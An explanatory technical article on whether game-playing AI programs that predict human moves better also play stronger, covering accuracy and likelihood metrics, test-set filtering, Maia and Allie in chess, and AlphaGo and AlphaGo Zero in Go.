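# Predicting human moves and playing strength in game-playing AI

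## How are human-move prediction and playing strength measured?

A game-playing program can aim to choose the move most likely to win, or the move a person would most likely play. It is an open question whether programs also get better at predicting human moves as they get stronger. The usual example of a stronger program that predicts them less well is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reported that AlphaGo Zero matched fewer professional moves than a network trained on human games, but within a day of training beat a player built on that network.

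### Engines, networks and search

An engine is a program built to win. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) are chess engines, and KataGo is a Go engine. All three combine a way of judging positions with tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move.

Many engines judge positions with neural networks. A policy is any rule or network that gives each legal move a probability, and a policy network is a neural network that does this. A value network estimates who will win from a given position. AlphaGo Zero has a single network with both outputs.

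There are two main ways to train a policy. Imitation learning produces a human policy by training a network on recorded human games. For each position, training raises the probability that the network gives to the move the person made. Self-play reinforcement learning uses the results of the program's games against itself, so it needs no human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play. In every position, a search guided by the current network produced better move probabilities than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network's policy towards the search's probabilities and its value estimate towards the game's result, and the improved network guided the next round of games.

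Silver and colleagues kept the same architecture and nearly the same training formula for their comparison network, but trained it to predict the human expert's move instead of the search's probabilities, and gave less weight to predicting the winner. A program that imitates humans and one that tries to win can therefore have nearly the same design but differ in what they learn to match.

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search. It examines its own moves, the opponent's replies and its answers to those, down to some depth. It then scores the final positions and passes the scores back up, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. To reduce computation, it prunes moves. Once one reply shows that a move is worse than an alternative already examined, the search drops that move without checking the other replies. Stockfish reports scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *Aligning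 Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested a version that computed these scores using rules written by human experts. The current version uses a small neural network, according to *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026).

Leela and AlphaGo Zero use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions one line of play at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest sum of two terms. The first is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The second is a bonus, which is large when the policy network gives the move a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search updates the averages along the path. After many simulations (1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero's training games),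 the program in match play picks the move it visited most.

### Playing strength

Playing strength is how well a program scores against opponents, and researchers usually report it as an Elo rating. If player A has rating a and player B has rating b, the expected score of A is

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. With a 200-point advantage, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. (The formula in Silver and colleagues uses the natural exponential instead of a power of ten. That would give 62%, but their statement that 200 points means a 75% chance of winning fits only base ten.) Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, note that some players on the same chess site are 2,600 points apart. Taken literally, the formula gives the weaker player about one point in three million games.

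Ratings are meaningful only as differences between players in the same pool. Most of the chess data comes from Lichess, a free online site whose rating system, Glicko-2, is derived from Elo. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg give the mean rating there as 1525, with 10% of players above 2000. Leela's developers rank its versions on an internal scale that does not line up with Lichess ratings. Human ratings from different pools also need converting. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) added 500 points to tournament players' ratings before giving them to models trained on Lichess games. Ratings can also come out unrealistically high when a program plays only earlier versions of itself, so the AlphaGo team included results against human champions in its calculation.

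A program's rating also depends on its search budget. AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search rated more than 2,000 points below the full program.

### Scoring a prediction

The standard measure of human-move prediction is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program's first choice is the move the human played. It requires only a chosen move, so it can also be applied to engines, which aren't designed to predict human moves. Tang and colleagues write that an engine's choices match human moves only where its approximation to the best move happens to overlap with what people do.

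Accuracy ignores everything below the model's first choice. Negative log-likelihood instead uses the probability the model gave to the move the human played. It is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions, and lower is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a model that gave every human move a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Imitation learning normally minimises this quantity, under the name cross-entropy, so it matches the training objective of a human-move model more closely than accuracy does.

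Perplexity is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood. It can be read as the number of equally likely moves that would leave the model just as uncertain. Tang and colleagues report that their model reduced perplexity on human chess moves from 4.67 to 4.07.

Suppose that in some position people play move A 45% of the time, B 40% and C 15%. The table shows how four predictors score on this position. One of the measures is Siu and Istead's expected accuracy, the average probability that a model gives to the move the human played.

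| Predictor (probabilities for A, B, C) | Move-matching accuracy | Expected accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies (45%, 40%, 15%) | 45% | 38.5% | 1.010 | 2.75 |
| A and B swapped (40%, 45%, 15%) | 40% | 38.3% | 1.016 | 2.76 |
| Overconfident (90%, 5%, 5%) | 45% | 43.3% | 1.695 | 5.45 |
| Engine that always picks B | 40% | 40% | infinite | infinite |

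No predictor can match more than 45% of the moves here, because it has to name one move and the most popular one gets 45%. The minimum possible loss is about 1.01 nats, which is the entropy of the human choices. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds this minimum is the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over the moves, where p is the human probability of a move and q is the model's. The divergence is about 0.68 nats for the overconfident model and 0.006 for the swapped model.

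The measures can rank the same models in different orders. Swapping A and B lowers accuracy by five points but barely changes the loss, while overconfidence leaves accuracy unchanged and raises the loss sharply. Expected accuracy is even higher for the overconfident model than for the true frequencies, so it is a poor guide to whether a model's probabilities are right. The engine contains no information about people, yet its match rate is 40%, only five points below the best possible score, so a respectable match rate is weak evidence that an engine plays like a human.

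Some papers also count a prediction as correct when the human move is among a model's first few choices. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses the top three, on the grounds that a player's choice is uncertain. By this measure, any predictor that ranks all three moves in the example position would score 100%.

### Why accuracy stops far below 100%

The highest possible accuracy on a test set is the average, across its positions, of the share of people who would choose the most popular move. Positions with an obvious move, such as a recapture, raise this ceiling, and positions with several reasonable moves lower it. Tang and colleagues call the ceiling "far below 100%", since even one player facing the same position twice may choose differently. Nobody knows the exact figure, because there is usually no record of how different people would play the same position. CSSLab, the University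 of Toronto group behind the Maia models (networks that predict human chess moves), notes that the vast majority of positions in real games occur only once.

The ceiling also depends on what information the predictor has about the player. Suppose half the people in the example are strong players, who choose A, B and C 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The other half are weak players, who choose them 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. The overall frequencies are still 45%, 40% and 15%, but a predictor given each player's rating can predict A for the strong players and B for the weak ones, and match 65% of moves. A program that plays one fixed move in each position, as most engines effectively do, can match at most 45%.

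*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest Maia-3 model predicts 57.1% of human moves correctly. An unknown share of the other 43% cannot be predicted by any model with the same inputs, so a two-point gain is a bigger improvement than it would be on a test where 100% was possible.

### What the test set leaves out

Researchers rarely test on every move of every game. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg set the pattern for chess with nine test sets, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each drawn from 10,000 games. They left out bullet and hyperbullet, the fastest games, because players may care more about the clock than about move quality. They also dropped the first 10 plies (a ply is one move by one player) of each game, because people often play openings from memory. Finally, they removed every move by a player with under 30 seconds left, because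 such moves may be close to random. About 500,000 positions remained in each set.

Later papers select test positions differently. Monroe and colleagues test on 884,049 positions from blitz games, which give each player roughly three to eight minutes. They exclude all positions after a player first falls below 30 seconds, and they describe cutting the first 10 "moves" of each game, which in ordinary chess usage would be 20 plies. Carlson drops only the first ply.

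These choices shift the results by several points:

- **Openings.** Siu and Istead ran the same models on one blitz test set with and without the first 10 plies. Maia-2 scored 52.3% without them and 49.6% with them, while a rival model called Allie went from 56.4% to 55.7%. Maia-2 had never trained on those plies, which explains its larger drop. The gap between the two models grew from about four points to six although neither model had changed.
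- **Time pressure and speed.** Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured Maia-3 at 57.5% under the usual filters, 57.0% on unfiltered blitz, and 55.5% once bullet and the slower rapid games were included.
- **Who is playing.** The Go network that Silver and colleagues trained on amateur games matched 60.4% of moves in other amateur games and 54.3% in professional ones. Professionals may be harder to predict, but the network was also further from its training data, and these two figures cannot separate the explanations.

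Dziwniel and Lu also trained a model that takes the clock as an input. It matched 59.1% of moves when players had less than 5% of their time left, and 54.8% when they had more than half. This does not mean that haste makes people predictable, because positions late in a game differ from early ones in other ways. But it is evidence against treating hurried moves as noise, which weakens the case for dropping them.

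At the highest ratings, much of the data may not come from human players. Carlson checked Lichess accounts and found that declared bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied 59–77% of the unfiltered data between 2900 and 3000, and 76–98% above 3000. Unless these accounts are removed, a test of how well engines predict elite players would largely measure how well they predict other engines.

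Accuracies are therefore comparable only when the programs are tested on the same positions. *Otter* (2026) compares its own model's 55.23% with the 53.25% that Tang and colleagues published for Maia-2, without rerunning Maia-2. The difference is just under two points, but restoring the openings to the test set changed Maia-2's accuracy by 2.7 points. Sampling error is much smaller, about a tenth of a point on a test set as large as the one Monroe and colleagues used.

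## How strong is a program that only imitates people?

For years, Go programs that predicted human moves better also played better. Between 2008 and 2016, the best networks went from matching about 35% of expert moves to matching 57%, and their play improved from very weak to the level of a good amateur. Chess researchers later found that an imitator can beat the people it copies, but its advantage is smaller when it copies stronger players, and if they are strong enough, it plays worse than they do.

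### Better prediction and better play in Go

In 2008, Sutskever and Nair trained a network with a single hidden layer on expert Go games. According to *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2015), it predicted 34.6% of expert moves, matching the best programs of its time, but could not play at any reasonable level. Maddison, Huang and colleagues trained much deeper networks on 160,000 games from KGS, an online Go server. Each network then played its first choice of move, without search, against an older program called GnuGo.

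| Network | Move-matching accuracy | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

By the Elo formula, about 1,200 points separate the top row from the bottom one.

The 12-layer network predicted expert moves about as well as a 6-dan amateur on the team, but it was a much weaker player. The amateur matched 52% of moves on the same prediction task, give or take six percentage points. Amateur Go ranks rise through the kyu grades and then from 1 dan upwards. The network won only 11.0% of its games against Pachi, a tree-search program ranked about 2 dan.

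Tian and Zhu (2016), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, reached 57.1% accuracy with a wider network. Their program darkforest won 27.3% of its games against a newer version of Pachi with the same search budget, so two extra points of accuracy came with a gain of roughly 190 Elo points. A later version, darkfores2, won 72.6% and held a steady 3-dan rank against people on KGS. But it had trained on professional games and learned to predict the next three moves instead of one, so the two points of accuracy don't fully explain the rise in win rate from 11.0% to 72.6%.

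AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, also began with a network that imitated people. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained this network on 28.4 million positions from games by KGS players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The most accurate version matched 57.0% of moves, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other research group. Small gains in accuracy again made a large difference to playing strength. A network with 55.9% accuracy won 67% of its games against the network that AlphaGo used in matches, which had 55.4% accuracy. That win rate corresponds to a difference of about 120 Elo points.

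One version in the same experiments was an exception. It matched 55.7% of moves, slightly more than the match network, but lost 68% of the games between them. It received only the stones and the recent moves as input, and averaged its predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of the board. The match network also had inputs describing tactics, such as how many stones a move would capture. These probably made a large difference only in the few positions that decided games.

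Tian and Zhu wrote that a network might predict most ordinary moves from local patterns and still lose because it missed the one or two critical ones. Move-matching accuracy gives every position the same weight, even though some positions affect a game's result more than others.

A more accurate network could also be too slow. The version with 57.0% accuracy took 55 milliseconds to evaluate a position, against 4.8 for the match network. When each guided AlphaGo's full tree search, the slower version won only 5% of the games.

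Without search, AlphaGo's imitation network had an Elo rating of 1517. On the same scale, Pachi was rated 1298, and Crazy Stone, a commercial program that had reached 6 dan on KGS, was rated 1929. The full AlphaGo program was rated 2890. Silver and colleagues equate one dan rank with roughly 230 points, which would make the network about 3 dan, at least three ranks below the players it learned from.

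### Why an imitator can beat the people it copies

Suppose five players face the same five positions. Each finds the best move in three, but they make their mistakes in different positions.

| Position | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | error | best | best | best | error | best |
| 2 | error | error | best | best | best | best |
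| 3 | best | error | error | best | best | best |
| 4 | best | best | error | error | best | best |
| 5 | best | best | best | error | error | best |
| Best moves found | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

If a group of players finds the best move 60% of the time in every position, a network that imitates them perfectly gives that move a probability of 60%. The network finds the best move as often as the players do if it picks moves at random according to its probabilities, but it finds the best move every time if it always plays the most probable one.

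Programmers use a setting called temperature to control how often the program plays less likely moves. The program raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the best move has a probability of 60% and two errors have 20% each, a temperature of 0.5 raises the best move to 82%, and a temperature of 0.1 makes it almost certain. At a low temperature, the program in effect plays the most popular choice among the people in the training data.

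Voting helps only when the best move is the most popular one. Suppose each player independently has a 60% chance of finding the best move, and everyone who misses it plays the same wrong move. A majority of five players is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 players about 98% of the time. If each player's chance is 40%, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. An imitator that plays its first choice therefore avoids one person's blunder but repeats the mistakes most people make.

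The original Maia is a set of nine neural networks that play chess without search, each trained on games by Lichess players from one 100-point rating band between 1100 and 1900. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain their bots' strength by comparing playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. They add that Maia 1100 still makes plenty of human-like blunders, as one would expect if many 1100-rated players share them.

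### Training only on weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Transcendence* by limiting how good the players in the training data could be. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model performs better than the best individual it learned from. They trained three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Lichess games from 2023, using only players rated up to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third.

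The models had to learn chess from the text of game records alone, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the team first measured the strength of three Stockfish levels in games against Maia bots on Lichess, then had each model play 100 games against each level. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays the move it rates most likely, the models trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The first was therefore about 500 points above the rating limit of its training data. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

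Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, the effect cannot occur at a temperature of 1. They assume that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any given position. With unlimited data, the network then learns the average of the players' move probabilities. If R(f) is the average quality of the moves of policy f, and f₁ to fₖ are the k players, then

R(average policy) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) / k ≤ the largest R(fᵢ).

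A model that chooses each move as often as the players it imitates performs at their average level, so it cannot be stronger than the best of them. At low temperature, where the model favors its most likely moves, it can be stronger, even if it imitates only one player. If that player usually plays the best move but sometimes moves at random, their most frequent move in each position is still the best one, so a model that always chooses it will outplay them.

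In the chess games, most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model trained on players rated below 1000 and compared its near-deterministic choices with moves sampled at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's winning chances by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than five in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

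Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to beat its training data because the players in that data were not varied enough. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes extra random errors, but a 1500-rated player may not resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. As evidence, they found that players' choices varied less in the datasets with higher rating caps. However, they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middlegame.

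A simpler possible explanation is that models like these can't play better than around 1500 after this training. All three had about 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and played without seeing the board. With that limit, the first two would play better than the players in their data and the third would not. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

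In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) isolated the role of independent errors by using invented facts instead of chess. Each simulated expert had the right answer for 20% of the facts and a random wrong answer for the rest. A language model trained on text from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

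People often share misconceptions, which a vote won't remove. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still outperform every individual if people write mostly about the subjects they know, because correct answers then make up more of the data. In chess, opening specialists might have a similar effect, because they reach the openings they specialize in more often than other players do and so supply more of the training moves there.

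### Where the advantage runs out

Only the weaker Maia models appear to play above the level of the players they learned from, although Anderson and colleagues wrote that all of them do. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked at the Maia bots' ratings on Lichess and found that they rose much less from one model to the next than the ratings of the players the models copied. They put the model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 hundreds of Elo points below the average player in that group, except in bullet games.

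Individual ratings fit this account. An undated Lichess page gives Maia-1100, the bot trained on 1100-rated players, a rating of 1432 in blitz, 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical. Lichess rates each speed separately, so the higher classical rating doesn't show that the bot plays better in slower games. *ChessArena* (2025), a test of how well language models play chess, likewise puts Maia-1100 at about 1600. Another undated Lichess page gives the bot trained on 1500-rated players a rapid rating of 1662. That is only about 150 points above Maia-1100's rapid rating, although the players it was trained on were rated 400 points higher.

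Extending that trend by another 400 points would give the bot trained on 1900-rated players a rapid rating of about 1810, below that of the players it imitates. Two ratings from unknown dates are weak evidence for a trend, but the direction agrees with what Jacob and colleagues found.

Go networks that imitate people also vary less in strength than the people they imitate. Maddison and colleagues gave their network the player's rank as an input, so that one network could imitate players of different strengths. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49.2% of games when imitating a 1-dan player and 67.9% when imitating a 9-dan player, a gain of about 135 Elo points. At 230 points per rank, real players eight ranks apart would differ by around 1,800. Jacob and colleagues add that Go programs based purely on imitation had not got past a middling expert level on online servers, even when trained on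 games by top experts and masters.

Jacob and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a lack of planning. A strong player often chooses a move after working through several lines and rejecting the alternatives, but the game record contains only the chosen move. A network without search must choose from what it has learned about similar positions, and it spends as much computation on a simple recapture as on a complicated attack. It is at less of a disadvantage in bullet, the one format in which the 1900 model kept up, because people have little time to calculate and rely more on intuition.

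Tian and Zhu describe this weakness in their Go bots, which played well across the whole board and made well-shaped moves but sometimes failed to keep a large group of stones alive in a local fight. The bots also occasionally lost to a ladder, a long forced chase whose outcome a player can work out by simple calculation. Ladders are rare in real games because players foresee the outcome and avoid them, so the network had few examples to learn from.

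Averaging removes individual errors, which helps the program most when it imitates weak players, because they make many errors. But the program does not calculate, and this hurts it most when it imitates strong players, because they calculate well.

A network can play well without search. Silver and colleagues took AlphaGo's imitation network, kept its structure and continued training it on the results of games against itself. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the original and, without any search, 85% of its games against Pachi. The network's structure could evidently support much stronger play than training on human moves had produced.

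In a similar comparison in chess, Monroe and colleagues used one architecture for both Maia-3, which predicts human moves, and Leela-CF, a network for the Leela engine. They trained Leela-CF on games that Leela had played against itself with a search of 600 positions per move. For each position, the network learned how much of the search had gone to each possible move, so its training data already contained the results of looking ahead.

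Leela-CF rated 2374 when it played its first choice without search, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best move. Monroe and colleagues set the scale by fixing an earlier searchless network at its published rating of 2299. That network learned from Stockfish's evaluations and belongs to a line of work that reached grandmaster strength without search. These ratings come from games between programs and aren't comparable with the Maia bots' ratings on Lichess. They show that a network can learn a good deal of planning when its training examples come from a strong and consistent planner. Human games are a poorer source because they give only one move per position, and that move is sometimes a mistake.

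### Measurements of newer human policies

The most informative test against people is of Allie, a chess transformer with 355 million parameters that learned only from human games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports 7,483 blitz games on Lichess between several versions of Allie and 2,412 people. To test how strong the network could be without search, one version always played its first choice and was told to imitate a 2500-rated player. The versions without search were still much weaker than 2500-rated opponents. Allie played about evenly with opponents at that level only when it added a modest tree search, which ran more simulations in positions where it predicted a person would think longer.

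A larger network would probably not have closed the gap. Doubling Allie's size had only a small effect on how well it predicted human moves, and its developers concluded that the supply of human games was the main constraint.

A program that copies one person has even fewer games to learn from. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) trained ten chess language models, each on the games of a different grandmaster. The models scored between 57.8 and 65.6 out of 100 against Stockfish on its lowest setting, level 0. The *Transcendence* experiment rated Stockfish level 1, one setting higher, at about 1550 on Lichess. Thinking times may have differed between the two experiments, but narrowly beating level 0 is far below grandmaster strength. The lowest-scoring models had the fewest training games, so this result reflects scarce data as well as a lack of calculation.

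A human policy can play below the rating it accepts as an input. Maia Chess, the project's website, offers a model that can target any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600. At the top setting, it predicts what a 2600-rated player would do, but Allie's results suggest that it would lose to real players at that level if it played without search. The same weakness appears in its predictions. By adding engine calculation, Carlson improved on Maia-3 by less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800, but by 21.9% for those above 3000.

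## Did AlphaGo Zero become stronger by playing less like people?

AlphaGo Zero's play became much more like people's during training. It began with random moves, and by the end its network's top-ranked move matched a professional's about half the time, although it was not trained on human games. A network trained only on human games matched professionals' moves three to five percentage points more often. In ELF OpenGo, a later program of the same kind, agreement with professionals rose quickly and then levelled off, while the program kept getting stronger.

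### AlphaGo's two policies

The 2016 AlphaGo already had one policy that imitated people and another that learned to win. Silver and colleagues trained the first on human games from KGS. They produced the second by training the first further in games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with no reward for predicting human moves. After a win, training raised the probability of the moves the network had made in that game, and after a loss it lowered their probability.

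Without search, the policy trained by self-play easily beat the one trained on human moves. With tree search, however, AlphaGo played better using the human policy. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

The search formula makes this explanation plausible. Suppose the search has run n simulations from a position, and N of them went through a particular move. The bonus for that move is

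c × P × √n / (1 + N)

where P is the probability that the policy gave the move and c is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. The search adds the bonus to the move's average value, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Take c = 1 and a move that the search hasn't tried. If the policy gives it a probability of 1%, the bonus reaches 0.1 after 100 simulations. At 0.1% that takes 10,000 simulations, and at 0.01% it takes a million. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one move can therefore delay the search for a long time when a different move is better. The human policy plays worse by itself, but it may more often give the right move enough probability for the search to find it.

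Self-play was more useful for judging positions. AlphaGo was stronger when its value network learned to predict the results of games between copies of the self-play policy rather than games played by the human policy. AlphaGo also used imitation to judge positions, by having a second human policy play simulated games to the end. This policy matched only 24.2% of expert moves but needed just two microseconds per move. AlphaGo averaged the results of these games with the value network's estimates, and this mixture won at least 95% of its games against the variants that weighted the two differently.

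AlphaGo therefore became stronger than its human policy by adding search and better judgement, while human games still determined which moves it considered first.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's best-known departure from human play came in its match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) dates the second game to March 10, 2016, and notes that several of AlphaGo's moves surprised the expert commentators. The most famous was move 37. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the chance of a person playing it at 1 in 10,000. This was the program's own estimate, learned from human games.

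In *From games to biology and beyond*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win. Hassabis cites the move as evidence that the program could go beyond mimicking human experts. He is clearly right about this move, because a program that only imitated people would almost never have played it. AlphaGo's search examined it despite that low probability and rated it above the usual choices.

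However, by AlphaGo's estimate, Lee Sedol's best-known move, move 78 in the fourth game, was as unlikely for a human as the program's own best-known move. Google DeepMind gives the odds as 1 in 10,000 for both. Move 78 helped Lee win his only game of the match.

The odds are also less extraordinary than they sound, because they refer to a single point on the board. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. If 200 of the legal moves each had a 1-in-10,000 chance, people would play one of them in 2% of positions, or about three times per game. The true figure may well be lower, since many legal moves are absurd and probably far less likely. Still, improbable moves are not rare in themselves, although few of them are good.

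Move 37 is weak evidence of how AlphaGo usually played, because people remember it for being unusual. The essay *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* describes the program's style as mostly human. According to the essay, its least human habit was making very large trades, giving up one part of the board for another, because it evaluated each position afresh instead of adding up good and bad exchanges. Finding out whether a program plays less like people overall requires counting its choices over many ordinary positions.

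### How often AlphaGo Zero matched professionals

Silver and colleagues made such a count for AlphaGo Zero. They tested three networks on professional games from the GoKifu collection. One was a supervised network trained to imitate KGS amateurs, and the other two learned through self-play. The supervised network and the smaller self-play network each had 20 residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut around them that makes very deep networks easier to train.

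| Network | Training | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 20 blocks | KGS games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks | 4.9 million games against itself, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 29 million games against itself, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The supervised network matched more professional moves than the self-play networks did, by 5.3 percentage points over the smaller one and 3.0 over the larger one. These gaps are small compared with how much the self-play networks had improved. A program that picks at random among 250 legal moves matches 0.4% of professional moves. Self-play started from that level, with no information about people, and produced a network that matched about nine-tenths as many professional moves as the network trained to imitate them.

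AlphaGo Zero matched 49.0% of the professionals' moves, but this does not show that its choices were better in the cases where it differed. The supervised network also missed 45.7% of the moves, even though it was trained to predict them. Many of both networks' misses probably come from positions in which professionals would differ among themselves, so a mismatch need not mean that the person made an error.

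The 40-block self-play network belonged to the stronger program, and it matched 2.3 percentage points more of the professionals' moves than the 20-block self-play network did. This is also evidence against the idea that agreement falls as strength rises.

Both self-play networks, which learned by playing to win, predicted the winners of human games better than the supervised network, which learned by imitating human moves. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the network's estimate and the actual result, divided by four so that it runs from 0 to 1. A network that rated every position even would score 0.25. The supervised network's error was 17% lower than that, and the 20-block self-play network's was 29% lower.

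In the preprint of the AlphaGo Zero paper, the text and the table are inconsistent about how well the supervised network predicted the winners of professional games. According to the text, its predictions were better, but in the table it has the largest error of the three networks. The next sentence of the text is about move prediction, where the supervised network did lead, so the word "outcome" in the text is probably a mistake for "moves".

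Part of the self-play networks' advantage in predicting winners may come from how Silver and colleagues trained them. A recorded game has hundreds of positions but only one result, so a network can memorize results instead of learning to judge positions. An earlier value network trained on KGS games did this, with an error of 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones, worse than calling every position even. To avoid the problem, Silver and colleagues gave the supervised network's value error only a hundredth of the weight used in self-play training. AlphaGo Zero had millions of fresh games, so they could weight move prediction and winner prediction equally.

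### What made AlphaGo Zero stronger

AlphaGo Zero matched fewer human moves than the supervised player but soon beat it, so Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play. The experiment can't show how much of the program's strength came from that difference.

The supervised network trained on amateur games, but the test used professional games. Training on a comparable number of professional games might have raised its score above 54.3%, which would have widened the gap in the table between imitation and self-play.

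The experiment also measured prediction and strength on different players. The accuracies are for networks without search, whereas both players in the strength comparison used search, with about 0.4 seconds per move. Search changes which moves a program plays. In a separate tournament, the 40-block network rated 3,055 when it played its first choice and 5,185 with search. Silver and colleagues report how often the network without search matched professionals, but not how often the program with search did, and the program with search was the one far beyond human level. It may have matched professionals either more often or less often than its network alone.

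Self-play produced a strong player even without search. Its rating of 3,055 is about 1,500 points above that of the 2016 human policy, and Silver and colleagues linked the two rating scales by using the same reference programs. But the newer network was also far deeper, so self-play can't explain the whole difference.

A search player's strength depends on both its policy and its value estimates. The supervised network was worse at predicting winners, so it may have lost mainly because it misjudged positions, and less because it chose more human moves. The 2016 results make this plausible, since AlphaGo had worked best with a policy trained on human games and a value network trained on self-play. A test would give the supervised and self-play policies the same value estimates and the same search. The 2016 result might not hold for AlphaGo Zero, because its policy learned from the search's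 probabilities, which can favor several moves at once, instead of only from wins and losses.

In a more controlled experiment on network design, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games, tested how well each predicted professional moves, and then combined each with AlphaGo Zero's search to measure its playing strength. Using residual blocks instead of the older design improved prediction of professional moves and raised the program's rating by over 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks into one made prediction slightly less accurate but still raised the rating by about another 600. They attribute this second gain partly to faster computation, but mainly to the network having to learn one representation of the board for both tasks.

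The larger self-play network had twice as many blocks as the smaller one, trained for over 13 times as long and learned from about six times as many games. Any of these differences could explain its extra 2.3 points of accuracy. The result shows that a stronger program can match people more often than a weaker one trained by the same method, but it doesn't show that the added strength caused the improvement.

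Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master also gives some evidence on whether starting from human games limited a program's final strength. AlphaGo Master had the same architecture and learning algorithm, but it trained on human games before self-play. It beat top professionals 60–0 online and rated 4,858, then lost a match to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. But AlphaGo Master also kept hand-designed inputs and simulated playouts from the older program, so the human games may not be why it was weaker.

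### Learning the human corner sequences and replacing them

Go players study joseki, established sequences of moves in a corner that leave both sides with an acceptable result. Silver and colleagues searched AlphaGo Zero's training games for five joseki common in professional play, including one called the small avalanche, and found all of them. The program had arrived at these sequences without being shown them, by looking for good moves, as the professionals had.

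In its choice of corner sequences, AlphaGo Zero first became more like people and then less like them. After 10 hours of training, its most frequent corner sequence included a weak move. At 47 hours, it most often invaded at the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges of the corner, using a variation that was also common among professionals. Later it found a variation that professionals had not known, and it came to prefer that one.

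It could find such variations partly because its training made it try unlikely moves. Before each search in a self-play game, the program mixed random noise into the network's probabilities for the next move, giving the noise a weight of one quarter. A move that the network had rated very unlikely could then receive enough simulations to show whether it was good. If it was, the search gave it a higher probability, and the network learned to do the same in later games.

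AlphaGo Zero's early games also resembled human play in some ways. After three hours of training it concentrated on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does, and after 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive. But it learned about ladders, the long forced chases that had troubled imitation networks, much later in its training than people do, since human beginners learn to read them among their first lessons.

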